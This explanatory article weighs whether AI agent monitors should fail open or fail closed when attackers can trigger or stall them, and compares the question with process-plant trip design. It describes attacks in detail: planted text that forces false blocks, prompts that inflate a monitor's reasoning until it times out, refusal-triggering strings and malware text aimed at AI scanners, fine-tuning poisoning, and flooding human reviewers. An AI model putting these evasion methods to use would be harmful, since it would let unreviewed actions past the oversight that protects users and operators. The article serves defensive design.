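# Should AI agent monitors fail open or fail closed when adversaries can trigger them?

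## What do "fail open" and "fail closed" mean for an agent monitor?

When a safety check gives no answer, a system that fails open lets the pending action go ahead, and one that fails closed stops it. Designers of valves, railway signals and firewalls have long had to choose between the two. The choice now matters for AI agents too, because many of them act only after an automatic check has cleared each action, and outsiders can often write text that the check has to read.

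An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that not only writes text but also acts, by making tool calls. Each call names a tool and supplies its arguments. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives "send e-mail" and "run SQL query" as examples. Suppose an office manager asks an agent that does the firm's purchasing to buy four toner cartridges for at most $300 and have them delivered to the office. The agent reads shop pages and reviews, fills a basket and pays with the firm's card. It works in a loop, in which it reads something, proposes a tool call, receives the result and proposes the next call.

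*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the information an agent has at each step as a trajectory with four parts: the user's task, the agent's observations so far, its memory, and its past actions. Only the task comes from the user. The observations come from whatever the agent has read, which a stranger may have written. For example, a shop page can contain text, invisible to human visitors, that tells the agent to buy something else. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

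The monitor, which many papers call a guardrail, is a separate check that runs before a proposed action is executed. It takes the trajectory and the proposed action and returns "allow" or "block". The tool call runs only if the monitor allows it; otherwise the agent halts or looks for another way. Monitors are replacing human approval in some widely used products. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people kept clicking "approve" but stopped paying close attention to what they approved. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the agent on most individual and team plans now sends each tool call through a classifier that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's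 environment.

### Rules, classifiers and language models

Monitors come in three kinds. The first, a rule-based monitor, checks fixed features of the proposed action, such as the tool's name or the payment amount, against hand-written rules. A rule might forbid payments above $300 or delivery addresses outside the firm's list. This kind of monitor is fast and predictable, but it cannot tell a sensible exception from a fraud, and an attacker can word things so that no rule matches.

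A classifier is a model that gives the same material a harm score *s*. The monitor blocks when *s* reaches a threshold *θ* and allows otherwise, and the operator can adjust *θ*. Zhou and colleagues judge that classifiers handle known types of attack well but do poorly on harmless-looking language and on attacks whose steps each look safe.

The third kind is a language model that reads the whole trajectory, writes an analysis and ends with a verdict, which ordinary software extracts from the text. It can compare what the office manager wanted with the instructions the agent read on a web page. It is also the slowest kind, and its running time depends on what it reads. Published attacks exploit this by planting text that prolongs the analysis.

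### The threshold and the default

Strictly speaking, "fail open" and "fail closed" describe only a monitor's default, which is what happens when the monitor returns no answer. The default is easy to confuse with the threshold, which is how suspicious an action must look before the monitor blocks it. The threshold applies whenever the monitor does return an answer. A rule-based monitor has no score, but its conditions can be strict or loose in the same way.

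The two settings are independent, and real systems combine them in ways that could mislead a buyer. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway for tool calls that includes a model-based check. The check denies a call only if the model labels it dangerous with a confidence above 0.90; between 0.70 and 0.90, the call goes through with a warning in the log. If the model is unavailable, the gateway denies every tool call on the system until the model recovers. The gateway therefore fails closed, but when the model is working, this check allows a call that the model rates dangerous at 0.85. The product that Shaw tested can have the opposite combination. Its "mode" setting determines whether the policy's refusals take effect, and its "fail mode" determines what happens when the policy service doesn't answer. The product ships with the fail mode set to open, so if an operator switches on enforcement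 and changes nothing else, even a strict policy stops blocking actions whenever the service is down.

A monitor gives no verdict when it returns neither allow nor block. It may have crashed, timed out, been unreachable, or produced an answer the software cannot read. Cisco's *Fail modes*, a manual page for the agent-security tool DefenseClaw, describes one switch for when the agent cannot reach the gateway and another for when the gateway returns something unusable, such as malformed data or a reply with the action missing. Both switches let the agent's action through by default.

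A decision that arrives too late also counts as a failure. Shaw injected faults into the decision service over 70 runs, and 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of the total, arrived after the two-second deadline. The service had reached a verdict in those cases, but the agent's side had already stopped waiting. Overload can also look like a breakdown to the caller, because each worker process admits 64 requests at once and answers the next with the same kind of error.

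A monitor can also return an ordinary block or allow when it could not fully evaluate the action. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a rule-based monitor that blocks any call whose effect it cannot determine, such as a general shell command or a market order without a price. In one desktop monitor that Zhou and colleagues examined, a limit on output length can cut off the analysis before the final answer, and the software then records the action as unsafe. In both cases the log shows a block, though the monitor never found anything wrong. By contrast, when the service in Shaw's tests loses its store of rate counters, it keeps running for roles without the strict settings. It treats the counters as zero and marks the affected rules "not evaluated", and the caller gets an ordinary allow.

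"Fail open" means different things in different fields. A circuit that fails open stops the current, whereas a monitor that fails open lets the agent continue. A valve that fails open lets fluid through, but that may be the protective position. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' safety bulletin *What if that "fail open" valve fails closed?* (2020) describes a cooling-water valve that needed air pressure to close, so the reactor would still be cooled if the air supply failed. A mechanical linkage broke, and the valve stayed shut while the control signal read "full open". The reactor overheated, and the emergency system dumped its contents into a containment pit. The valve's default covered only a loss of air. Similarly, a monitor's default covers only a missing verdict and doesn't help when the monitor returns a confident but wrong one.

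### Four orders for toner

In safety engineering, a protective system trips when it acts, for example by shutting down a plant, braking a train or blocking an agent's action. A demand is a dangerous event that calls for a trip. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand's teaching slides on industrial safety systems, reduces the system's possible failures to two: not acting on a demand and acting without one.

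Suppose first that the monitor works. A shop page contains hidden text telling the purchasing agent to add a $500 gift card and email the code to a stranger. The agent proposes the payment, and the monitor blocks it. The firm loses a few minutes but keeps its money.

In the second case the order is genuine, but the firm has just moved offices, and the classifier blocks the order because the new delivery address looks like a sign of a diverted parcel. This is a spurious trip, meaning the monitor tripped when nothing dangerous was happening. The office runs out of toner and an honest shop loses a sale. Counting spurious trips takes some judgement. *LEANGUARD* reports 15,291 stopped calls in one set of benign test episodes, but 9,431 of them lacked an authority or approval, as expected in a read-only deployment.

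A spurious trip that an attacker causes on purpose is a forced trip. For example, a shop posts a review on a rival's page, filled with phrases that resemble an attack, and every purchasing agent whose monitor reads the page refuses to buy from the rival. The immediate damage is the same as from an accidental trip, but the attacker chooses the victim and the time and can do it repeatedly, so a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary orders is a poor guide to how often forced trips will happen.

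In the third case, a missed demand, the gift-card order reaches the monitor, the monitor returns "allow", and the firm pays. Missed demands can be common. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) tests a supervision layer for robots. The layer missed 38.7% of violations overall and 75.2% of those that involved a person standing too close.

In the fourth case, the monitor runs out of time while checking the page, so the default decides whether the order goes through. If the monitor fails open, the genuine order arrives as usual, but the gift-card order also goes through unchecked. If it fails closed, the gift-card order is blocked, but so is the genuine one, which harms the office and the shop. The default has to be the same for both orders because the missing verdict is what would have distinguished them. An attacker who can stall the monitor can therefore exploit either setting, by stalling it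 on the gift-card order if it fails open or on the genuine order if it fails closed. When Zhou and colleagues staged this kind of attack on a test shopping site, an agent whose timeouts defaulted to "allow" submitted a payment that no monitor had reviewed.

The firm can also escalate a blocked or undecided action to a person or a second check. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how this works for agents built with its software. The run pauses at the sensitive call, the application saves the run's state, and the same run resumes once somebody has approved or rejected the call, possibly much later. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a rule-based monitor first returns corrective feedback, such as a note that a parameter is missing. The agent may retry up to a set limit, after which the monitor blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. That person may not respond, so escalation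 also needs a default for when nobody answers.

In a degraded mode, the agent keeps working with reduced permissions while its protection is impaired. The purchasing agent might still compare prices and fill baskets but be unable to pay. In a bypass, someone deliberately runs the agent with a protective function switched off. Claude Code has a setting for this, which is labeled as dangerous. A monitor that fails open can leave the agent just as unprotected, but without anyone deciding this at the time and perhaps without anyone knowing.

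### Why stopping can do harm

The usual presumption in computer security is against failing open. *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, classes it as a design flaw and attributes it to a wish to keep systems running and limit support costs. But security and safety are separate aims, and the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, has a term for each. A *fail secure* system stays secure when it fails, though the failure may still do damage. A *fail safe* system prevents damage when it fails, though its security may be compromised. An agent monitor that fails closed is fail secure, but whether it is also fail safe depends on what the agent was doing at the time.

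Engineers call the condition they want after a trip the safe state: the one they believe to be least harmful. For a single purchase, "nothing happens" usually qualifies, since the firm can order toner tomorrow. A longer job is different, because a block cancels the next step and leaves the earlier ones in place:

- An agent moving customer records to a new database has copied half of them and already pointed the website at the new copy. If the monitor blocks it there, the other half of the customers have no records.
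- An agent holds a lock, a flag that keeps other programs from changing the same data. While it waits for permission to continue, so does everybody else.
- The purchasing agent cancels a late order with one supplier and is about to pay for its replacement when the monitor trips. The second order lapses unpaid, and the firm has neither.
- A defensive agent has revoked three of five stolen passwords. A block at that point protects the intruder, and mass revocation of passwords is just the sort of action that looks destructive to a monitor.

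A shutdown is not always safe. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety systems in process plants (IEC, 2003) notes that some safe states exist only while the process is continuously controlled. The standard also classes spurious trips, in which a safety system activates without need, as "safe failure". Lundteigen and Rausand give reasons to doubt that label. Restarting after a trip brings its own hazards, repeated false alarms erode confidence in the system, and an airbag that inflates during normal driving can cause a crash. For agents, *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) lists delayed medical care, denied service and downtime among the harms that failing closed can cause.

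*AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes a gate for robots that fails closed for ordinary actions but can keep a short list of emergency actions authorised in advance, including releasing a dangerous force and returning to a marked safe position. A robot arm that freezes while pressing on someone is still unsafe. In software, the equivalents would be releasing a lock or rolling back a half-finished migration. A gateway like the one in *Governed MCP* would block even these, because it denies all tool calls while its checking model is down.

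If an agent stops whenever its monitor flags an action or returns no verdict, anyone who can trigger a flag or stall the monitor can stop the agent. If the agent continues without a verdict, anyone who can stall the monitor can get a harmful action through unchecked.

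## How can an attacker trigger or stall a monitor, and what does each default then cost?

An attacker can make harmless work look dangerous so that the monitor blocks it, slow the monitor until it misses its deadline, or overwhelm the people who review its alarms. Each attack requires a different kind of access, and some of the most striking results come from attackers who had far more access than a stranger on the web would.

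*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard terms for attackers' access, which researchers usually describe in relation to the model under attack. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A gray-box attacker knows something about the system, such as its standing instructions, and a black-box attacker can only send queries and see the answers. With agents, an attacker can also gain access by publishing something the agent will later read, as the shop in the toner example does by writing a product review. Most of the published attacks on agents in the survey succeed with black-box access.

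### Making harmless work look dangerous

Most research on attacks against safety checks concerns harmful material that gets through. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025; first version 2024) was the first paper to set out the opposite problem for language models. Its setting is a chat service in which the user's software wraps each request in a stored template and sends it to a server, which refuses anything its safeguard flags. The attacker wants the server to refuse everything a particular user sends.

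The paper considers four attackers. Two can change the template on the user's machine, by exploiting a software flaw or by tricking the user into installing a bad template. One of these has the safeguard's weights, while the other can only query the safeguard. The remaining two can slip bad examples into the data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. One relies on the bad examples alone, and the other also plants a phrase in the user's template to trigger the refusals.

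With the weights in hand, the attacker needed about 30 inserted characters to make Llama Guard 3, Meta's open safety classifier, reject over 97% of harmless requests. The requests included general questions, programming tasks, maths problems and reading comprehension. The attack did worse when the attacker had less access, and usually when the inserted text stood at a random place in the request:

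| Attacker's access | Target | Rejected, text at end | Rejected, text at start | Rejected, text at random place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Queries only | Llama Guard 3 | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| Queries only | GPT-3.5 | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| Queries only | GPT-4o | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

An attacker can also prepare the text on one model and try it on another. Text prepared on Llama Guard 3 made Llama Guard 2 reject 65.8% of requests but had almost no effect on GPT-4o (0.7%). A newer safeguard wasn't necessarily more resistant. Across the seven white-box settings Zhang and colleagues tried, attacks succeeded on average 76% of the time against the original Llama Guard and 93% against Llama Guard 3.

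Fine-tuning GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on twenty poisoned examples led it to refuse 78% of harmless requests, but only when the requests contained a trigger phrase. Ten examples with no trigger phrase led it to refuse 57% of harmless requests. The same attacks on GPT-4o produced refusal rates of 12.5% and 2.3%, respectively. A shop that wants to sabotage a rival has no access to the training data of someone else's monitor, so it could not use this attack.

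An agent's monitor is easier to reach than these safeguards because it reads the attacker's page in the ordinary course of its work, so the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. But the attacker doesn't control where the page lands in the monitor's input, so the last column of the table is the closest match. The attack also worked better on short requests than on long ones, and a monitor that reads a whole trajectory also reads a lot of other text. The 97% figure is therefore probably too high for most agents, although an operator who uses an open model as a monitor gives every attacker white-box access.

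Zhang and colleagues also tested two existing defenses, one that randomly perturbs the input and one that adds a protective prompt. Both weakened the attack, but on ordinary traffic the safeguard then caught fewer than 30% of the unsafe requests and rejected more than 10% of the harmless ones. An operator using either defense would have had fewer attacker-triggered rejections but missed many more unsafe requests.

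Later attacks required less access. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, studied systems that look up documents before answering a question. Their attacker can add a text to the document collection, for example by editing a Wikipedia page or posting a blog, but can't read the rest of the collection or query the model. The planted text made the model refuse to answer. With one text per targeted question, refusal rates on the HotpotQA collection ranged from 65% to 97% across eight models, and GPT-4 refused 79% of the time. On two other collections, GPT-4 refused about a quarter of the questions. The team first excluded every question the system couldn't answer without an attack, so ordinary refusals don't inflate these rates.

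These refusals came from the answering model's own safety training, not a separate monitor. The attacker also had to know the questions in advance, which limits attacks on a general assistant but hardly limits attacks on an agent that buys office supplies. The GPT-4 result makes GPT-4o's low scores above less reassuring, because a different kind of planted text disrupted a large model fairly often, even though Zhang and colleagues suggest that models which reason better are harder to disrupt.

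Attackers can also trigger monitors with images. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to harmless photographs and tested them on four guard models, which check an image and a user's request together. In their scenario, a competitor posts such photos online, and an image-editing service rejects them when people try to use them. With the larger of two levels of alteration, the guards rejected 76% to 86% of realistic requests that the attacker hadn't seen beforehand, compared with at most 0.4% for the unaltered photos. The researchers lowered that baseline by selecting photos and requests that raised no alarm to begin with, but the increase is still very large.

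The attacker could also choose the category, such as violent crime or sexual content, and the guard gave the harmless photo that label in 77% to 81% of cases. A service that penalizes repeat offenders might then act against the user's account. Routine image processing lowered the attack's success rate only a little, from 78% to 61% with smoothing and to 71% with compression.

This attack needs the guard's weights, and photos prepared for one guard fooled the others less than 4% of the time. Shi and colleagues see this low transfer rate as an advantage for the attacker, since a company could disrupt a rival's service without harming its own. It also helps an operator who keeps the monitor's weights private.

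The closest evidence on agents themselves comes from a side effect of an attack meant to slow a monitor down. Zhou and colleagues planted text in software projects read by OpenHands, an open-source programming agent. Its monitor slowed down and also began to rate ordinary development steps as medium or high risk. It had given no high-risk ratings in the same project without the planted text. The attacker only needed to get a file into a repository that the agent would read.

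An attacker who deliberately triggers the monitor causes the same disruption under either default, because the monitor still returns a verdict. Switching to fail open therefore won't end these stoppages.

### Text planted to make models refuse

People have already used refusals against working AI systems. The simplest case involves a test string that Anthropic publishes for developers in its documentation page *Handle streaming refusals*. The string makes the company's model, Claude, refuse to continue, so developers can check that their software handles a refusal.

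According to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, anyone who could get the string into something Claude read, such as a support ticket, wiki page or log file, could stop it from responding. Many applications resend the whole conversation with each request, so a single planted string kept causing refusals until somebody removed it from the history. Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026.

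Before the patch, people used the string for several purposes. In *The Refusal String Attack*, clawtom (2026) describes a scheduled agent whose session ended every time it fetched a certain Wikipedia talk page, where another user had left the string. That user only needed to be able to edit the page. In *Blocking Claude*, aphyr recommends the same string to site owners who want to keep Claude from reading their pages, though in aphyr's tests it worked in only some parts of a page. The security writer Olejnik points to a case closer to agent monitoring, in which an automated reviewer reads a submitted document that contains the string and the run ends before any of the checks execute.

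Malware authors then found they didn't need a special string. In June 2026, a family of malicious software packages called Shai-Hulud began to carry text on subjects that models refuse to discuss, placed before the harmful code. Many companies now have a language model read a package before they install it, and the text was meant to make that model refuse. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that the affected packages included several legitimate tools for biologists.

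In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) of JFrog, a software-security company, gave one of these files to several models. Claude's safety layer cut off the analysis however he submitted the file. Gemini's did so when he called the model from a program but not when he used the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read to the end and reported both the planted text and the malicious code. In the blocked cases, the model had often started to describe the malware correctly before the safety layer replaced its answer with a refusal, so a more capable model would not have helped in those cases.

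The attacker in this case wanted the language model to return no verdict. If the scanning software reads "no answer" as "nothing found", it fails open and lets the malware through. Cohen warns against this reading. The trick defeats only a pipeline that relies on the language model first. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) relays the assessment that conventional detection methods still catch these files.

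The effect of a planted refusal depends on which model refuses. If the agent's own model refuses, the agent stops and the monitor's default is irrelevant. If the monitor refuses, it returns no verdict, and its default determines whether the agent continues. The same few lines of text can then help a saboteur stop the agent if the monitor fails closed, or help a thief get past the monitor if it fails open. Either attack takes almost no computing power. Anthropic could disable its test string with one change, but refusals of dangerous subjects are harder to remove because the safety layer is designed to produce them.

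### Making the monitor too slow to answer

Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who can reach the agent only by publishing a web page, adding a file to a public repository or sending a message. The attacker can't see the monitor's model, instructions or output, and can't choose the user's task or make the agent visit a page. The attacker can judge success only from indirect signs, such as long delays, and needs enough computing power to run a similar open model privately and test texts on it.

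On eight models, including one used to prepare it, the planted text stretched the monitor's written analysis to between 13 and 63 times its normal length. Six older methods for slowing down language models reached at most 1.2 times against one of these monitors, because they try to distract the model with unrelated work, and a monitor mostly sticks to its safety analysis.

The experiment that bears most directly on defaults used a test shop with ten web pages. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, attempted ten tasks such as product search, filling a basket, checkout and account management. A monitor called WebGuard judged each action separately. The researchers ran the tasks once on the clean site and three times with hidden text in the pages, changing only what happened when the monitor was slow.

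| Condition | Tasks completed | Average time per step | Tokens per task | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean site | 5 of 10 | 1.3 s | 793 | 0 |
| Attack, no timeout | 4 of 10 | 35.3 s | 31,203 | 5 |
| Attack, 30 s timeout, then allow | 6 of 10 | 22.3 s | 2,409 | 17 |
| Attack, 30 s timeout, then block | 3 of 10 | 57.5 s | 5,644 | 34 |

(Tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write, and operators usually pay by the token.)

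Without a timeout, the checkout task was affected most and took nearly 22 minutes over 15 steps. When the timeout let actions through, the agent finished the checkout in 11 steps. Ten of the checks timed out, and the agent filled in the payment details and submitted the order without review. When the timeout blocked actions instead, it stopped 34 of the agent's 55 actions, and the agent completed only three tasks.

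Delays can spread to agents that never read the planted text. In another experiment, a supervising program handed work to four agents that shared one monitor, which handled one request at a time. One agent working with poisoned material took up more than 12 minutes of the monitor's time. Throughput fell by 23.3%, and the unaffected agents waited between 113 and 146 seconds. With a 30-second deadline, all of their delayed requests would have timed out without a verdict. One poisoned document could leave several other agents unreviewed if the monitor fails open, or halt them if it fails closed.

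A deadline would prevent this pile-up only if it also ended the monitor's work on the slow request. If the monitor keeps working past the deadline, as Shaw's decision service did, the other requests in the queue still have to wait.

The 12-minute check was an extreme. Across all the tasks with several cooperating agents, text planted in a tool's output made checks about ten times slower on average. The effect varied by subject, with the monitor producing 12.3 times as many tokens in healthcare tasks but only 1.3 times as many in legal ones. Programming agents face a different problem because the planted text remains in the project. A poisoned README, the project's introductory file, multiplied the monitor's reasoning 26-fold on average, and it keeps doing so for every developer whose agent opens the project. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the time spent on checks in one ordinary task would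 grow from a little over two minutes to almost an hour.

### Three countermeasures that fell short

Zhou and colleagues looked at three ways to stop the slowdown. The first was to screen out the planted text before it reached the monitor. When they tried a commonly used prompt-injection detector, it gave the text less than a 0.1% probability of being an attack. The detector looks for hijacking instructions, but the text reads like fluent safety analysis.

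A hard limit on the length of the monitor's answer keeps computing costs down, much as the timeouts in the shop did. But it often cuts the monitor off before it gives a verdict, which leaves the decision to the default. In the shared-monitor experiment, a check that had reached its limit let through malicious content that it would normally have blocked.

The remaining idea was to use a more capable model. Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes matters worse because a better model follows the planted structure more faithfully, but their results support that claim unevenly. With the web-shop text, checks by GPT-4o-mini became 27.6 times slower, while checks by two reasoning models slowed less, by 6.9 times for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.8 times for Qwen3.5-9B.

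These ratios can also mislead in the other direction. In the separate tests of monitors alone, Qwen3.5-9B wrote the longest analyses, over 500,000 characters, because it writes around 20,000 even when nobody is attacking it. Missing a deadline depends on total time, not on the slowdown ratio alone. A model that normally takes 15 seconds will use up a 30-second limit after a twofold slowdown, while one that takes one second can slow down twentyfold and still finish in time.

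ShieldAgent, which checks the actions of agents that control a desktop computer, resisted the text fairly well. It runs on a model trained to give short answers, and the researchers made it run 14 times slower only by forcing it to keep writing past the point where it would have stopped. An attacker in their threat model can't change how the operator runs the monitor, so this result is weak evidence of what a stranger could do with a web page.

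### Does the attacker win under either default?

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the web-shop experiment that "the attacker wins regardless of which failure mode the defender chooses", but neither the evidence nor the logic supports so strong a claim.

With only ten tasks, a gap as wide as six against three would turn up more than a third of the time even if the default made no difference to how many tasks the agent finished (Fisher's exact test, treating the runs as independent, gives *p* = 0.37). The agent was also weak, failing half the tasks on the clean site. Some of the figures are puzzling, since the condition without a timeout has five timeouts, and a 30-second limit can't by itself produce an average step of 57.5 seconds. The researchers attribute the six successes under "allow" to timeouts that spared the agent some false alarms the hidden text would have caused. This might explain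 why the agent did better than in the attack without a timeout, but not why it did better than on the clean site, which had no hidden text. That one-task difference may well be luck.

The count of blocked actions is more reliable. Blocking on timeout stopped 62% of the actions the agent attempted, on a site where no check had timed out before the attack. An agent blocked that often is barely usable, whatever the exact effect on completed tasks.

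The payment also went through without review, but it was the one the user had asked for. The attack removed the check, and nobody then exploited its absence. To steal money from an agent whose monitor fails open, an attacker has to both stall the monitor and get the agent to propose a harmful payment. The second step can fail, for instance because the agent's own model may ignore the malicious instruction. The malicious content that got past the shared monitor comes closest to a complete demonstration, but elsewhere in the paper the researchers call the step from a stalled monitor to a safety bypass only "plausible".

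Attackers who stall a monitor can have different aims, and the default determines which of them succeeds. A thief who wants the gift-card order to go through gains nothing by stalling a monitor that fails closed. A saboteur who wants the rival shop to lose its sale gets only a delay if the monitor fails open, which averaged 22 seconds per step in the test. Only an attacker who would be equally happy with a theft or a stoppage succeeds under either default.

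It follows that the operator should ask which of the two losses is worse, and a little arithmetic helps. Suppose that the monitor has just timed out on an action. Let *q* be the probability that the action is harmful, *L* the loss if a harmful action runs, and *B* the cost of blocking a genuine one. Failing open then costs *qL* on average and failing closed costs (1 − *q*)*B*. The two are equal when

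*q* = *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If a day without toner costs the office $20 and the gift card costs $500, failing closed is cheaper when more than 20/520 of the stalled orders, or about one in 26, are fraudulent. If an agent is in the middle of revoking stolen passwords, a block might do far more harm than a wrong action, and failing open could then be better even if a sizable fraction of the stalled actions were harmful.

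In ordinary reliability work, an engineer could estimate *q* from past records, but here attackers can change it. Once thieves learn that a monitor fails open, they will stall it on the orders they want to get through, which raises *q*. Saboteurs who learn that it fails closed will stall it on genuine orders, which lowers *q*, and they will do so when *B* is highest, such as in the last hour before a deadline. A default that looks right on last year's data may be wrong once outsiders know about it.

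Failing open also risks losses that are harder to undo. Money sent to a stranger or a deleted database is often gone for good, while the office can reorder toner the next day. A stoppage is also usually noticed because somebody is waiting for the result, whereas an unreviewed payment looks like a completed task. These differences favour failing closed for purchases and deletions. The case is weaker when a block would leave work half finished, and weaker still when thousands of agents visit the page containing the planted text, since many small stoppages can add up to a greater loss than one theft.

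### Swamping the people who review alarms

An attacker can target the person who reviews doubtful actions, so sending those actions to a person does not necessarily remove the need to choose a default. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) treat human oversight as a computer system that somebody might attack. Several of them work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The paper is a threat model, a structured list of what could go wrong, and contains no measurements.

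Ditz and colleagues see two main openings for denial of service. The first is the software that shows reviewers what the AI is doing and helps them decide. If that software is reachable from the internet, an attacker can flood it with traffic or crash it by exploiting a flaw. In the paper's terms, the reviewers then lose epistemic access, roughly the knowledge needed for good oversight. The second opening is the network connection of reviewers who work at a distance from the AI system. An attack on that connection takes away their causal power, the ability to act on what they know, so they may understand that something is wrong and have no means of stepping in.

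Both attacks require the attacker to reach the reviewers' own equipment. A simpler method is to flood the reviewers with cases, which needs only the access discussed earlier, because every forced trip that the operator escalates gives them another case to read. If each case takes two minutes, a planted review that trips the monitors of 100 purchasing agents creates more than three hours of work, and the attacker can plant another one the next morning. Zhang and colleagues advise users who notice many failed requests to inspect their systems by hand, which is a sensible way to find the cause but adds to the same workload.

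A real alarm in that pile may wait for hours. If the operator treats unanswered requests as refused, every agent with a case in the queue stops, including those that never met the planted text. If unanswered requests count as approved, the one harmful action the attacker cares about can go through unreviewed among the false alarms. Tired reviewers can also let it through by approving whatever comes next. Anthropic saw a mild form of this in users of its programming agent, even without an attacker. Ditz and colleagues list fatigue among the things that weaken oversight, though they don't connect it with deliberate false alarms. Shi and colleagues expect that frustrated users will sometimes switch the safety check off altogether. Neither group tested this, so we don't know how many false alarms it would take.

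Ditz and colleagues recommend the usual network defenses against floods of traffic: watching for unusual volumes, separating human from automated traffic, and limiting what any one source can send. These would do little about forced alarms, which come from the operator's own agents through the proper channel and look like normal requests for help. Forced alarms are also cheap to produce. Zhou and colleagues put the cost of producing one more variant of their repository text at seven cents, while two minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour costs a dollar.

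## How do process plants decide when to trip?

Oil refineries and chemical plants have protective systems that can fail in the same two ways as an agent's monitor. If the system doesn't trip when it should, the plant may catch fire, and if it trips for no reason, the plant can lose days of production. Engineers estimate how often each failure will happen before they build anything, using formulas simple enough to check by hand. The formulas depend on assumptions about where faults come from, and some of those assumptions are wrong when somebody causes the faults on purpose.

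### From sensor to valve

A plant usually has two automatic systems. The control system continuously adjusts valves and heaters to keep pressures, levels and temperatures where the operators want them. The safety instrumented system stays passive until a measurement goes out of bounds, then brings the plant to a safe state. *TPK4120* (Vatn, 2022), a set of lecture notes on reliability, divides the safety system into sensors, a logic solver and final elements. The sensors take measurements, the logic solver (often a special-purpose computer) determines whether they require a trip, and the final elements (typically valves) carry it out.

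*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a pipeline that runs from equipment rated for 139 bar to equipment rated for only 48 bar. Three transmitters measure the pressure. When at least two of them read 48 bar, the logic solver closes two shutdown valves. The valves sit one behind the other, so either can stop the flow. The protection fails if two transmitters, the logic solver, or both valves fail, and its probability of failure is roughly the sum of the probabilities of those three events.

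In an agent, the text the monitor reads takes the place of the pressure readings. The monitor's rules or model act as the logic solver, and the software that withholds the tool call acts as the valve.

Plants normally keep the safety system separate from the control system so that a single fault can't both create a danger and disable the protection against it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2008), a reprint of the official guidance to the process-industry standard IEC 61511, illustrates this with a level sensor that serves both systems. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller opens the inlet valve to raise the level. The safety system relies on the same reading, so it does not detect that the vessel is overfilling.

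Many agent monitors have this weakness by design, because they also rely on the page that misleads the agent. A monitor that got the payee and amount from the payment system and ignored the shop's text would be closer to having its own sensor.

### Placing the trip point

IEC 61511 requires designers to write down a trip point for each measurement. According to the guidance, it must lie outside the normal operating range but short of the value at which the hazard begins, with an allowance for measurement accuracy and for the time the system needs to respond. For a rising pressure, the highest acceptable trip point is

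*T* = *D* − *rt* − *e*,

where *D* is the danger limit, *r* is how fast the pressure rises, *t* is the time from crossing the trip point to stopping the flow, and *e* is how far the transmitter may read too low.

Suppose Ye's pipeline normally runs at up to 40 bar and the designer treats 48 bar as the danger limit. (The remaining numbers are invented.) In a fault, the pressure rises by 0.5 bar per second. The system takes six seconds to stop the flow, so the pressure rises another 3 bar in that time, and the transmitters can read 0.5 bar low. The trip point can therefore be at most 44.5 bar. Setting it at 42 bar would leave more room for a slow valve but make ordinary fluctuations more likely to trip the plant.

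If the valves took 20 seconds to close, the formula would give 37.5 bar, which is inside the normal range. No trip point would then be both safe and usable, and the designer would have to buy faster valves or run the pipeline at a lower pressure.

Agent monitors that check actions before they run have an advantage over plant trip systems, because a payment stays unsent while the monitor decides, whereas pressure in a plant keeps rising while the logic solver works. The researchers chose the 30-second deadline in the web-shop experiment, and no physical hazard required it. Waiting does cause growing harm when an agent holds a lock or has moved half of a customer database, so the plant's calculation of response time applies more directly in those cases.

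A trip also doesn't have to stop everything. In one heating process the guidance describes, cutting the flow to less than 10% within a minute may be enough. The guidance advises designers to work out what prevents the hazard rather than demand a full shut-off. The standard itself calls for a list of states that are safe one at a time but dangerous together, such as several units releasing material to the same flare. Operators of large numbers of agents could similarly consider what happens when one planted text stops all of them at once.

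### Why plants set a limit on spurious trips

The standard requires a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function, as well as a target for missed demands. The plant chooses the maximum rate. Ye says engineers often neglect this requirement because the standards classify spurious trips as safe failures and provide no formula for calculating their rate.

Fewer spurious trips mean less lost production and fewer restarts, which are risky because people can make mistakes during them. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that shutdowns and restarts also stress equipment, and Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, add the emissions from burning off gas in a flare. Ye also warns that operators who stop trusting a safety function may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. Too many spurious trips can therefore cause missed demands.

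Engineers measure missed demands by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system would fail to act if a dangerous event happened at a random moment. The standards sort this probability into four safety integrity levels. For systems that rarely have to act, level 1 covers probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and each higher level is ten times stricter, up to level 4, which covers 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

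### Voting between sensors

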